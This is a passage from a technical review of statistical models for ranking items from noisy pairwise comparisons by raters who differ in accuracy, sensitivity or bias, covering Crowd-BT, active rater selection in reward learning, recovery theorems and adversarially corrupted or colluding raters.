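The 400 also comes from setting w = 0, which places no value on learning about raters. A weight of 5 was best only at the 98% level. This is plausible for a dataset with mostly good raters, where testing them reveals little.

The fast updates lose some accuracy too. After all 12,728 judgments, they ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly, about the same as the pooled fit and 1.6 percentage points below the full Crowd-BT fit. A project that uses them to choose questions should probably refit the full model at the end.

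### Planning for the final ranking

Crowd-BT needs the weight w because information gain is only a stand-in for what the project wants, which is an accurate ranking. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, made the accuracy of the final ranking the objective. They treated the purchase of comparisons as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next:

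- The state is the record of all answers so far and who gave them, which determines the current beliefs.
- The action is the choice of the next pair and rater.
- The reward is the rise in the expected accuracy of the best current ranking after the answer.

The rewards add up to the total improvement in expected accuracy by the time the budget runs out. Testing a rater may bring no immediate reward, but it increases later rewards if it leads to better choices of rater. An optimal policy would therefore balance the two kinds of learning without any weight w.

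Computing that policy is infeasible for realistic problems because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of answers. Even with equally reliable raters, the researchers could compute it exactly for at most four items. Their approximate policy treats each question as if it were the last and picks the one expected to improve the ranking most. It models the items' strengths, which are positive and sum to 1, with a Dirichlet distribution, and each rater's accuracy with a Beta distribution. After each answer, it approximates the updated belief with distributions from the same families, matching its means and overall spread. Finding the best ranking is NP-hard for a general belief, but for a Dirichlet belief it only requires sorting the items by their parameters.

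However, looking only one answer ahead loses most of the benefit that the decision process was meant to provide. The approximate reward has no term for what an answer reveals about the rater, so in this respect the policy resembles Crowd-BT with w = 0. It learns about raters only as a by-product, but this was enough to shift work toward the better ones in a simulation with 15 raters whose accuracies ranged from 0.4 to 1. In simulations with equally reliable raters, the policy asked about some neighbouring items ten times as often as about distant ones.

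With simulated raters of average accuracy 0.8, the policy ranked items more accurately than both random questions and Crowd-BT's rule, especially on small budgets. With 100 items and 50 raters, Crowd-BT's rule did worse than random questions. But Chen, Jiao and Lin ran it only at w = 1, below the range of 5 to 10 that the 2013 paper recommends, so the comparison doesn't show how well the rule works when tuned. On a version of the reading data with 7,898 judgments by 217 raters, the policy was more accurate at small budgets, but Crowd-BT eventually reached similar accuracy.

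Selecting each question took 41 seconds with 100 items and 50 raters, which is a long wait for raters paid by the task. The paper suggests sending out several of the top-scoring questions at once.

### Dropping poor raters

Neither of these methods comes with a guarantee on how many comparisons it will need. *Adaptive Sampling for Heterogeneous Rank Aggregation from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) proves such a guarantee for a simpler model. In that model, rater k orders any given pair correctly with probability 1/2 + Δ_k, however close the items are. Every Δ_k is positive, so there are no reversed raters.

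One algorithm builds the ranking by inserting items one at a time into a sorted list. To compare a new item with one already in the list, it asks randomly chosen raters the same question until the votes clearly favor one item or it reaches a set number of questions. The new item's final position is very probably right, so the algorithm uses it to grade the answers it has just collected. It then puts a confidence interval around each rater's share of correct answers and drops any rater whose interval lies entirely below another rater's.

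The algorithm is slow to drop raters. With nine raters, ten items, a 5% allowed chance of error and 400 answers from each rater, the intervals extend about 10 percentage points either way, so a rater stays until another rater scores more than about 20 points higher.

For a single rater with margin Δ, the number of comparisons needed to rank N items with error probability at most δ is proportional to

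N · Δ^(−2) · (log log(1/Δ) + log(N/δ))

The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on Δ^(−2), where Δ is the margin by which a rater's accuracy exceeds 50%. Suppose three raters are right 95% of the time and six are right 55% of the time. The best margin is 0.45 and the average is 0.18, so asking raters at random takes about six times as many comparisons as asking only the best one. Wu, Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs about as many comparisons as the best rater alone would, plus extra terms that become negligible for large N if the number of raters, M, grows more slowly than √N.

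That condition is hard to meet. The algorithm drops no raters until it has about 2M² · log(NM/δ) answers, and if M is as large as √N, it has by then inserted a large share of the items using the full pool of raters. The original reading data had 624 raters for 491 documents, far more than √491 ≈ 22. The guarantee suits a small permanent team with a long list of items better than a crowd.

In simulations with nine raters, three of them accurate, and 10 to 100 items, Wu, Jin and colleagues found that the algorithm usually needed barely more comparisons than one that knew the best rater in advance. These simulations also depend on treating a rater's repeated answers to the same question as independent, while a person would probably just repeat the first answer. Each rater must have answered the same question dozens of times, because the algorithm had enough answers to start dropping raters once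 it had inserted the first item into a list of one.

### When a less reliable rater is more informative

The same choice arises in reward learning, where an AI system uses human feedback to estimate what it should aim for. RLHF is the best-known case. Researchers in this field call raters "teachers" and usually describe each one by a sensitivity γ_k that multiplies score differences, so rater k picks i over j with probability σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)). A rater with γ_k = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high γ_k almost always picks the better item.

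Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that it is often better to ask a less sensitive rater than the most sensitive one. Suppose A is slightly better than B. A perfectly sensitive rater always picks A, which reveals the order but not the size of the gap. A less sensitive rater sometimes picks B, and the frequency of those mistakes shows that the gap is small.

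One can work out how strong this effect is. The statistical information that an answer carries about a gap d is

γ_k² · σ(γ_k d) · (1 − σ(γ_k d))

For a given gap d, an answer gives the most information about its size when γ_k d is about 2.4, meaning the rater picks the better item 92% of the time. At a gap of 1, a rater with sensitivity 10 makes one mistake in about 22,000 answers and provides only 1/43 as much information about the size of the gap as a rater with sensitivity 1. At a gap of 0.1, the more sensitive rater provides 79 times as much information as the less sensitive one.

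A low accuracy parameter has no such advantage, because reversing answers at random only destroys information. Mistakes are therefore useful only if they become more common as items get closer.

Barnett and colleagues' algorithm picks the rater whose answer should leave the smallest expected error in the estimated rewards. It favours sensitive raters when it is unclear which item is better or the size of the gap is very uncertain, and less sensitive ones once the order is fairly clear. The researchers tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 raters, whose sensitivities ranged from 0 to 4, and 100 randomly chosen pairs. It estimated the rewards more accurately than always asking the most sensitive rater, always asking one with sensitivity 1, or choosing at random. The sensitivity of the most informative rater fell as more questions were asked.

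This result is useful only when the size of the gaps matters, as it does when a system has to trade one goal against another. It also requires knowing each rater's sensitivity, which the algorithm takes as given. Without that knowledge, frequent mistakes could be due to either a small gap or a poor rater.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) relaxed that requirement. If two raters judge the same pair many times, their error rates give the ratio of their sensitivities. A rater who picks the better item 95% of the time is about three times as sensitive as one who picks it 73% of the time. The estimates were rough in simulation. With the higher sensitivity set to 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25.

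Their system also decides when to stop asking and act, and it plans several steps ahead. In a simulated task, it recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors with sensitivities of 0, 0.01 and 50. It earned more when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random, and with a random professor it typically failed to find the best conference. It also beat systems that collected all their feedback first, but those systems relied on the professor with sensitivity 0.01, who is right only 52% of the time even at the widest gap in the paper's example.

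### Choosing raters for language-model data

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to conversations. It assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and chooses the rater and the pair of responses together to narrow the range of plausible weights as much as possible. This is called D-optimal design, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes it as particularly popular for collecting preference data.

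In this design, a rater's sensitivity matters only through the information formula above. For a fixed pair, the method can therefore choose a less sensitive rater over a more sensitive one, as Barnett and colleagues found. When it can also choose the pair, a very sensitive rater is no longer at a disadvantage, because the method can show that rater a closer pair. A rater with sensitivity 10 is right 92% of the time at a gap of 0.24. The case for asking less sensitive raters is therefore strongest when the pairs are fixed in advance or drawn at random, as in the restaurant test.

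*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) points out that many methods assume a rater's expertise is the same in every context. A single sensitivity value per rater can't represent someone who judges code well and medical advice badly, and a system that relies on it will send some questions to the wrong person.

Freedman and colleagues warn that choosing raters by estimated sensitivity might mean rarely asking some groups, because the estimates could correlate with education, seniority or cultural background. They suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions. Rarely asking these raters is worse than giving their answers a low weight, because an analyst can change a weight later but can't recover answers that were never collected.

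## Raters who differ in sharpness or bias

Crowd-BT and BBQ treat a careless rater as equally careless on every pair. Many raters are not like that. Someone with a rough eye for picture quality may be unable to choose between two good photographs and still reject a badly blurred one every time. The sensitivity γ_k, which reward-learning researchers use, describes a rater of this kind:

P(k says i beats j) = F(γ_k (s_i − s_j))

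F is the logistic function σ in the Bradley–Terry version and a normal cumulative distribution function in the Thurstone version. A gap of 2 has the same effect on a rater with γ_k = 0.5 as a gap of 1 has on a rater with γ_k = 1.

### Search engines and translation judges

The raters in an early version of this model were search engines. Volkovs and Zemel (2012), in *A Flexible Generative Model for Preference Aggregation*, merged the result lists of 21 to 25 engines into one ranking per query and gave each engine an "adherence" θ_k between 0 and 1. Their model describes which pairs appear as well as which item wins, but for any given pair it reduces to

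P(k says i beats j) = σ(2θ_k (s_i − s_j) / (v_i + v_j))

where v_i is the model's uncertainty about item i. On the larger of two datasets, with 1,692 queries, a 0-to-100 measure of the quality of the top result rose from 39.88 for pooled Bradley–Terry to 41.77. On the smaller one it barely moved, from 38.05 to 38.17. The adherence parameters can't take all the credit for the gain, because the model differs from Bradley–Terry in other ways too. The winning version also set each θ_k from queries whose relevant documents were already known. When the model learned θ_k from the result lists alone, it switched off three engines that the known answers had favoured, and the rankings were worse.

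*IRT-based Aggregation Model of Crowdsourced Pairwise Comparisons for Evaluating Machine Translations* (Otani, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2016) models judges' sensitivity using item response theory, the statistics of exams. An exam question "discriminates" well if strong students are much more likely than weak ones to get it right. Here the translation systems are the students, and a judge's sensitivity is the discrimination. Each judge compared a system's translation of a sentence with that of one fixed baseline system, and could call a tie. The probability that judge k rates system i at least as good as the baseline is σ(γ_k (s_i − b)), where γ_k is the judge's sensitivity, s_i is the system's quality and b is a threshold for that sentence. Replacing b with a second, higher threshold gives the probability that the system wins.

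To test the model, Otani and colleagues replaced some judges' decisions with random ones. With half of the judges noisy, the correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.929 to 0.807, compared with a fall from 0.931 to 0.769 for a model with no judge parameters. Comparing every system with one baseline saves a lot of work when a new system is added, but the baseline has to be of middling quality. A baseline that won about a third of its comparisons and lost about a third worked well. One that lost 69% gave inaccurate scores, because beating it was little evidence of which of the other systems was better.

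### The heterogeneous Thurstone model

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, put the sensitivity into Thurstone's original account of a noisy choice. Rater k's impression of item i is

z_i = s_i + ε_i / γ_k

where ε_i is random noise, and the rater picks the item with the stronger impression. A rater with γ_k = 2 has half as much noise as one with γ_k = 1. Normally distributed noise gives Thurstone's Case V with a sensitivity for each rater, and noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, gives the Bradley–Terry version. Because the model describes an impression of every item, it also covers raters who rank three or more items at once. Crowd-BT, which reverses the outcome of a comparison, has no natural extension of this kind.

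A negative γ_k describes a reversed rater. Because γ_k can cross zero during fitting, fitting the model doesn't require searching through combinations of raters who might be reversed.

The fitting algorithm is alternating gradient descent. Suppose rater k picks i over j, and let u = 1 − σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j)) be the probability that the current model gave to the opposite answer. Each round of the Bradley–Terry version does three things:

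1. For every answer, it raises s_i and lowers s_j in proportion to γ_k · u.
2. It subtracts the mean from all the scores, so that they sum to zero.
3. For every answer, it changes γ_k in proportion to (s_i − s_j) · u.

Surprising answers from sharp raters therefore move the scores most. In the third step, picking the weaker item lowers a rater's γ_k more when the gap between the items' scores is larger. For a rater with γ_k = 0.5, this mistake lowers γ_k about 15 times as much at a gap of 3 as at a gap of 0.3.

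The loss is convex in the scores when the sensitivities are held constant, and in the sensitivities when the scores are held constant, but not in both together, so the starting point matters. Jin and colleagues start with equal scores and γ_k = 1 for every rater. Like Crowd-BT's usual starting point, this assumes that most raters are trustworthy. The loss also averages over each rater's answers before averaging over raters, so an answer from a rater who gave five counts eight times as much as one from a rater who gave forty. This seems a poor choice when some raters leave early.

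### What the data can determine

Two sets of parameters predict the same data if they give the same product γ_k (s_i − s_j) for every rater and pair. For example, doubling all the scores and halving all the sensitivities leaves every product unchanged. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that, if at least two items have different scores, only such rescaling and adding a constant to all the scores leave the predictions unchanged. If all the items were equally good, every rater would choose at random and the data would contain no information about γ_k.

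Xu and colleagues remove the freedom by making the scores sum to zero and the sensitivities multiply to 1. A sensitivity is then meaningful only relative to the rest of the panel. If three raters have sensitivities of 0.5, 1 and 2, and a fourth joins who is eight times as sensitive as the sharpest of them, the four values become 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 8, and all the score gaps double, although the first three raters have not changed. Crowd-BT's η_k does not depend on the rest of the panel, because 1 − η_k is the rater's own error rate on obvious pairs.

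The scaling factor can also be negative, which gives an upside-down solution like Crowd-BT's, with the sign of every γ_k changed. Xu and colleagues exclude this solution by requiring every γ_k to be positive, but then the model can't describe a rater like Tove, who reversed every answer. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the sensitivities average 1 and allows individual ones to be negative. A vote weighted by sharpness then in effect decides the ranking's direction, so one sharp reversed rater can outvote two duller honest ones. If the two honest raters have sensitivities of 1 and the reversed rater has −3, the average is negative, so the convention flips the ranking and the sensitivities become −3, −3 and 9.

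Xu and colleagues point out that γ_k measures how strongly a rater responds to the ranking that the model has learned. That ranking could be wrong, so γ_k does not measure correctness under any of these conventions.

The free scale also interferes with regularization. On real data, Jin and colleagues add Crowd-BT's imaginary item, which pulls the scores toward zero with weight λ. But halving the scores and doubling the sensitivities reduces this penalty without changing the fit, and repeating this reduces it further. The combined objective therefore has no minimum unless something else sets the scale, so the measured effect of λ may partly depend on when the algorithm stopped.

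### Mistakes on easy pairs

The two families differ most on obvious pairs. The table compares a rater with η = 0.9 to one with γ = 0.5. The last two columns show how strongly a vote for the weaker item pulls the estimated gap down, measured as before by how fast the vote's log-probability changes with the gap.

| Score gap | Picks better item, η = 0.9 | Picks better item, γ = 0.5 | Pull of a wrong vote, η = 0.9 | Pull of a wrong vote, γ = 0.5 |
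|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.49 |

The rater with γ = 0.5 makes more mistakes at a gap of 1, but the rater with η = 0.9 makes more once the gap exceeds about 4. This is because the error rate of the rater with γ = 0.5 keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows, while that of the rater with η = 0.9 never falls below 10%.

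The pull of a wrong vote follows from these error rates. With d for the gap and p = σ(d), it is

- accuracy model: (2η − 1) · p(1 − p) / P(wrong vote)
- sensitivity model: γ · σ(γd)

In the first formula, p(1 − p) shrinks toward zero as the gap grows, while the probability of a wrong vote stays above 1 − η. Under an accuracy model, a wrong vote on a wide gap is therefore treated as a slip and has almost no pull. A sensitivity model has no term for slips, so the same vote can only mean that the gap is narrower than it looked, and its pull rises toward the maximum of γ.

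Sensitivity models are vulnerable to the occasional misclick, especially by a sharp rater. A wrong vote at a gap of 1 from a rater with γ = 10 has a pull of 10, while in Crowd-BT no vote can have a pull above 1. Fitting the model to that vote will also lower the rater's γ, which is a mistake because the rater is still sharp on close pairs.

Accuracy models have the opposite weakness. If a rater who never misclicks prefers an item that the model scores far below the other, the vote is evidence that the estimated gap is too wide, but Crowd-BT mostly ignores it. Xu and colleagues argue that modeling errors as reversed labels suits crowds with random or hostile workers but not AI judges, which are rarely hostile and differ mainly in how well they detect small differences.

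We can't tell from close pairs alone which description is right. When gaps are small, both formulas are almost straight lines, and they nearly coincide when γ = 2η − 1. At a gap of 0.5, a rater with η = 0.9 and a rater with γ = 0.8 both pick the better item about 60% of the time. We also can't tell from pairs that all have the same gap, because for any η above 0.5, some γ between 0 and 1 gives exactly the same probability.

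Telling slips from low sensitivity requires many answers from the same raters on pairs that range from close to obvious, preferably with gold pairs at the obvious end. If the error rate levels off above zero there, the raters are slipping. Suppose a rater with η = 0.9 judges equal numbers of pairs with known gaps of 1 and 5. A model with only a sensitivity parameter fits best at 0.46, which predicts 61% right on the close pairs and 91% on the wide ones, where the true rates are 68% and 89%. About 490 answers are needed before the data favour the correct model by 20 to 1 on average. Most crowd workers give a few dozen, so the evidence has to come from many raters together, and it will be weaker if the gaps are estimated too.

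An analyst can use both parameters, γ_k for sharpness and η_k for slips, but this doubles the number of unknowns per rater. The calculation above suggests that most datasets don't contain enough information to estimate both precisely.

### How much the choice of family matters

In the simulations by Jin and colleagues, the choice hardly mattered. They created 20 items with scores between 0 and 1 and nine raters, three sharp and six dull, who each gave about 152 answers. In half of the settings, a third of the raters in each group were reversed. The table shows rank correlations with the true order, averaged over 100 runs.

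| Sharp raters' γ | Dull raters' γ | Reversed raters | Pooled Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Sensitivity model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | none | 0.812 | 0.933 | 0.934 |
| 10 | 0.25 | a third | 0.485 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | none | 0.671 | 0.764 | 0.769 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | a third | 0.323 | 0.742 | 0.766 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | none | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.880 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | a third | 0.627 | 0.879 | 0.880 |

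The simulated answers came from the sensitivity model, which favoured it in the test, but without reversed raters its lead over Crowd-BT was at most 0.008 at this number of answers. Both models beat pooling by a wide margin when some raters were reversed or when the sharp raters were much sharper than the dull ones. They gained little over pooling when the raters were more alike and none were reversed. With sensitivities of 5 and 2.5, for example, pooling scored 0.910, Crowd-BT 0.912 and the sensitivity model 0.916. A ranking probably depends mostly on how much weight each rater gets overall, and both models give most of the weight to the sharp raters.

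With half as many answers, both models could also produce a reversed ranking. In one setting with reversed raters (γ of 5 and 0.25), the sensitivity model's correlation averaged 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.380, compared with an average of 0.805 without reversed raters. Those figures are consistent with about six of the 100 runs reversing the correct ranking.

The families did not differ clearly on real data either. On the reading-difficulty comparisons, the best rank correlation across four values of λ was 0.347 for pooling, 0.374 for Crowd-BT and 0.376 for the sensitivity model. Crowd-BT led at λ = 1, by 0.374 to 0.366, and the sensitivity model led at the other three values. A project without gold labels could not identify the best λ, so the fairest comparison is perhaps at λ = 0, where the sensitivity model led by 0.361 to 0.349.

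Jin and colleagues also asked 199 online workers which of two countries had more people, using 15 countries and 16 pairs per worker. The rank correlations were 0.752, 0.771 and 0.790 in the same order. Each increase reflects only one more correctly ordered pair, since the three methods ordered 92, 93 and 94 of the 105 possible pairs correctly. Two of the countries, Ethiopia and the Philippines, differed by only about 0.1 million people.

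### Raters swayed by irrelevant features

Some raters are neither dull nor careless but respond to something they should ignore, such as which item is on the left. Earlier work had removed such raters along with all their answers. The model of Bugakova and colleagues, called FactorBT, tries to keep the answers that they did think about:

P(k says i beats j) = q_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − q_k) σ(r_k · x_kij)

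With probability q_k, the rater judges properly. Otherwise the answer depends on x_kij, a list of features the analyst declared irrelevant. A feature has the value 1 if only item i has it, −1 if only item j has it, and 0 if both or neither do. The list r_k gives how strongly the rater reacts to each feature. The fit maximizes the log-likelihood of all the answers plus Crowd-BT's imaginary-item term.

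Suppose a rater judges properly 60% of the time and otherwise picks the left-hand item 88% of the time (r_k = 2). For a pair with p = 0.8, this rater picks the better item 83% of the time when it is on the left and 53% when it is on the right. A model that ignores position uses only the average, 68%, and gives both kinds of vote the same weight. Under FactorBT, a vote for the better item was a proper judgment with probability 0.58 if the item was on the left and 0.91 if it was on the right, so votes that went against the rater's bias get more weight.

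Besides the reading data, Bugakova and colleagues tested the model on search results, where they knew which side should win. In one dataset, 194 workers on a platform owned by Yandex compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth. The pages were unnamed, but some workers could recognize Yandex from the fonts and background, and workers on the platform tended to favour it. The researchers also added simulated workers who always chose the left-hand page, up to one for every real worker. Only FactorBT and the plain Bradley–Terry model ranked Google ahead however many were added, and only FactorBT's estimate stayed stable.

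The other dataset compared Yandex's results for a query with Google's results for a spoiled version of the query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry". Half of the simulated workers always chose the left-hand page, and the other half always chose Yandex. FactorBT and Crowd-BT both got the right answer, but Crowd-BT looked more stable, although it has no term for either bias. Bugakova and colleagues said this case needs further study.

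One possible reason is that a preference for Yandex is much harder to detect than a preference for one side. Software can put items on random sides, so position varies independently of quality. But the Yandex design appeared on every Yandex page and on no Google page, so a worker who likes the design can give the same answers as one who likes the results. Estimating a bias reliably requires a feature that sometimes appears with the better item and sometimes with the worse one.

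FactorBT's parameter estimates are also uncertain. In a simulation with two irrelevant features, the estimated reactions correlated only 0.50 and 0.47 with the true ones. The estimated scores correlated 0.92 with the true scores, but the paper also reports a ranking accuracy of 0.51, which is close to chance, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

When answers are cheap, a simpler remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and balance the results. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which combines comparisons by AI judges, applies a correction of this kind before fitting any scores. Balancing the order doesn't remove bias from features of the items themselves, and the analyst also has to decide which of those features are irrelevant. A worker who prefers a cleaner page design may be expressing a real preference, but FactorBT would treat it as bias if design had been listed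 as irrelevant.

### Reliability that depends on the items

A single number per rater also can't describe someone who is good at judging some items and bad at judging others. Yu and colleagues give an example with three answers to a coding question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A coding expert ranks them A, B, C, and two general-purpose raters rank them B, A, C. In a sensitivity model, each rater must have either the consensus order or its exact reverse, apart from noise. The expert's order is neither, because it puts A above B but still puts C last. The pooled probability that A beats B is 31%, and more comparisons make the wrong answer more certain.

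They add a second term to the model for systematic disagreement and suggest a separate γ for each rater in each domain where the data allow it. *EigenBench* (2025) replaces the single sensitivity with a list of weights for each judge, one for each hidden aspect of the items.

*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* by Gupta and Narayanan describes an earlier approach that uses measured features of the items. Their basic model computes the probability that i is truly better from the difference between the two items' features, and each rater reverses the truth with a fixed probability. This resembles Crowd-BT, except that each pair has one true answer shared by all raters, as in the Dawid–Skene model. A similar EM algorithm fits the model. The extended model clusters pairs with similar feature differences and gives each rater a separate reversal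 probability in each cluster.

The extended model helps only if a rater's reliability varies from pair to pair. In a test on wine data, six simulated raters had reversal rates of 5% to 30%, and each rater's rate was the same for all pairs. The basic model recovered 97.9% of the true preferences and the extended model 98.0%, compared with 95.9% for majority vote. In the next test, the raters were five simple classifiers that judged which of two handwritten digits was larger. Each had learned from only three or four of the 16 available features, so its reliability depended on the digits being compared. Majority vote got 78.0% right, the basic model 78.1% and the extended model 79.7%.

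Gupta and Narayanan also had five people rate recordings of children telling a story, but those recordings had no known true order to check the results against. The digit test is therefore the best evidence for the extension, but each of its raters judged an unusually large number of pairs, about 370,000. A crowd worker with 20 answers spread over five clusters would have four in each, far too few to estimate a reversal probability.

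## When the true ranking can be recovered

In simulations, Crowd-BT and the sensitivity model recovered the true order well when most raters were honest. Those results cover only the simulated raters and items, whereas a recovery theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. Such a theorem assumes a model of the raters and gives a number of answers that is enough to recover the true ranking with high probability. Some theorems also give a lower bound, a number of answers below which every method fails in at least one case. A method is called minimax optimal if the two numbers match up to a constant factor.

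Many of these theorems are about finding the K best items. If every estimated score is within e of the true score, the top-K list is correct when the true scores of items K and K+1 differ by more than 2e, because each of the two errors can close the gap by at most e. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which ranks language models separately for each task, uses this margin. It also cites proofs that the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit reaches the best possible rates when all raters follow the same model. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of answers, so resolving a gap half as large takes four times as many answers.

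### When a known share of answers is reversed

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, used Crowd-BT's formula with a single η for the whole crowd. Each answer comes from a faithful rater with probability η, which is above 1/2, and otherwise from one who reverses the true preference. The pairs are chosen at random, and each chosen pair gets the same number of answers. If item i has strength w_i = e^(s_i), the gap that matters is Δ = (w_K − w_(K+1)) / w_max. When the analyst knows η, the number of answers needed to find the top K of n items is proportional to

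n log n / ((2η − 1)² Δ²)

The factor (2η − 1)² comes from the signal-to-noise ratio. For a pair on which faithful raters choose the better item 60% of the time, the last column shows the number of answers needed before the observed share favoring that item is expected to be two standard errors above 50%.

| η | Share choosing the better item | Distance from 50% | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
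| 1 | 60% | 10 points | 96 |
| 0.75 | 55% | 5 points | 396 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 2 points | 2,496 |
| 0.55 | 51% | 1 point | 9,996 |

Reversals multiply the signal, which is the distance of the win probability from 50%, by 2η − 1, as in Crowd-BT. The noise in a single answer hardly changes, with a standard deviation that stays between 0.49 and 0.50. Averaging N answers divides the noise by √N, so N has to grow as 1/(2η − 1)² to keep the same accuracy.

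Random clicking does less damage than reversed answers. If a share 1 − η of the answers are coin flips, the factor becomes η². When 20% of answers are affected, coin flips multiply the required number by 1.6, and reversals multiply it by 2.8.

The method of Suh and colleagues first undoes the shrinkage. If a share Y of the answers favours item i over item j, then (Y − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1) approaches the faithful raters' share as answers accumulate. With η = 0.6, the correction changes an observed 52% to 60%, but it also multiplies the noise by five. The method then estimates the items' strengths from the corrected shares and refines the estimates one at a time by maximum likelihood.

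The lower bound has the same form, so the method is minimax optimal. The proof uses a family of rankings that differ only in which item is at the edge of the top K. Each answer gives an amount of information about the correct ranking that is at most proportional to (2η − 1)²Δ², so with too few answers, any method must often pick the wrong ranking. In simulations with 1,000 items, the number of answers needed was almost perfectly proportional to 1/(2η − 1)².

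This formula doesn't account for who gave each answer, which can greatly increase the number of answers needed. With 60 faithful and 40 reversed raters, η is 0.6 and the project needs 25 times as many answers as it would with faithful raters only. An analyst who could tell which 40 raters were reversed would flip their answers and need no extra ones. Crowd-BT's separate η_k for each rater is meant to make this reduction possible, but it requires several answers from each rater.

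### When nobody knows the share

If η is unknown, the number of answers that Suh and colleagues can prove sufficient rises to the order of

n log² n / ((2η − 1)⁴ Δ⁴)

For 1,000 items with η = 0.6 and Δ = 0.4, this is about 1,100 times the earlier figure, ignoring constants, which the theorems don't specify. The increase comes from having to estimate η first. A reversed rater is reversed on every pair, so the mixture can be estimated from how a rater's answers to two or three different pairs vary together. But the correction divides by 2η − 1, so small errors in the estimate have a large effect when η is near 1/2. If η is 0.55 and the estimate is 0.53, the analyst divides by 0.06 instead of 0.10. The researchers did not test this version because it needed too much storage even for a moderate number of items.

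Suh and colleagues conjecture that the loss is unavoidable for methods that estimate η and then plug it in, and they leave open whether other methods could avoid it. There is some reason to think other methods could, because reversals shrink every item's expected win rate toward 50% by the same factor and so don't change the order. If each answer is about a new random pair, an analyst can rank the items by counting wins, without knowing η. They cite a proof that counting is optimal under roughly this design. The proof does not carry over to their own design, where many answers are about the same pairs and the effect of which opponents an item happened to face doesn't average out.

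### Pairs with false results

Someone who wants to promote particular items would choose which answers to reverse. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) let an adversary who knows everything change, add or delete the results for some pairs. To see what is possible in principle, they assume unlimited honest answers on the other pairs, so those results give the exact Bradley–Terry probabilities. The analyst doesn't know which pairs have been corrupted.

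In their example, five items are compared in seven pairs. The adversary changes the results of 1 against 3, 1 against 4 and 2 against 4.

| Item | True strength | Strength that fits the altered data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 21 | 12 |

Item 1 moves from last place to second, and item 5 drops from first to third. All seven results fit the false strengths perfectly, so the data contain no sign of tampering. The tampering works because the three altered pairs are the only comparisons linking items 1 and 2 to items 3, 4 and 5.

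Agarwal and colleagues proved that the true strengths can be recovered if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, the true results between the groups outnumber the false ones. Given any false set of strengths, the items can be grouped by the ratio of their false strength to their true strength. A result within a group fits both sets of strengths, while a result between groups fits at most one. If true results are the majority across every division, every false set of strengths is therefore ruled out. If false results make up half or more across some division, the adversary can raise the strengths on one side, as in the example, and the false strengths then fit at least as many results as the true ones.

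A ranking can therefore be fragile even when nearly all the data are good. Suppose two batches of 50 items each have results for every pair within the batch, but only nine pairs link the batches. If five of those nine results are false, the relative position of the batches can't be recovered, even if the other 2,454 results are correct. Fixing this requires more links between the batches, not more comparisons within them. The errors need not be malicious, since a single careless rater may have judged all nine linking pairs.

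Choosing pairs at random avoids such weak links. For random comparison graphs, the theorem shows that recovery is possible if fewer than a quarter of each item's results are false, and can fail if more are. The limit is a quarter rather than a half because, when the items are divided into two equal groups, only about half of each item's comparisons are with the other group. An adversary who can falsify a quarter of each item's results can therefore falsify about half of the results between the groups.

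Checking every division is impractical for large datasets, so Agarwal and colleagues also designed a faster filter. Bradley–Terry gaps sum to zero around any loop of pairs, so a loop where they don't must contain a false result. The filter removes enough results to break all such loops. Its guarantee is weaker, since the share of false results it can tolerate per item is of order log d / log n, where d is the average number of pairs per item and n is the number of items. For sparse graphs, this share falls toward zero as n grows.

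### Raters who collude

In most projects, the unreliability comes from the raters, and each pair gets a mixture of good and bad answers. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) assumes that F of K raters are "Byzantine", a computing term for participants who may do anything. These raters know the true scores, the algorithm and everyone else's answers, and they can coordinate. The other raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the analyst doesn't know which raters are Byzantine.

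Rank Centrality, a popular method that pools all raters, fails when bad raters always vote for the weaker item. Its error then stays above a fixed level however much data there is. In a simulation with 200 items, the ranking became no better than random when about 30% of raters did this. The true strengths were spread evenly between 1 and 100, so honest raters picked the stronger item about 69% of the time on average. If 28% of raters always vote against the stronger item, its share of votes drops to 0.72 × 69%, or about 50%, which is consistent with the simulation. These raters do more damage than Crowd-BT's reversed raters, who sometimes pick the stronger item by accident.

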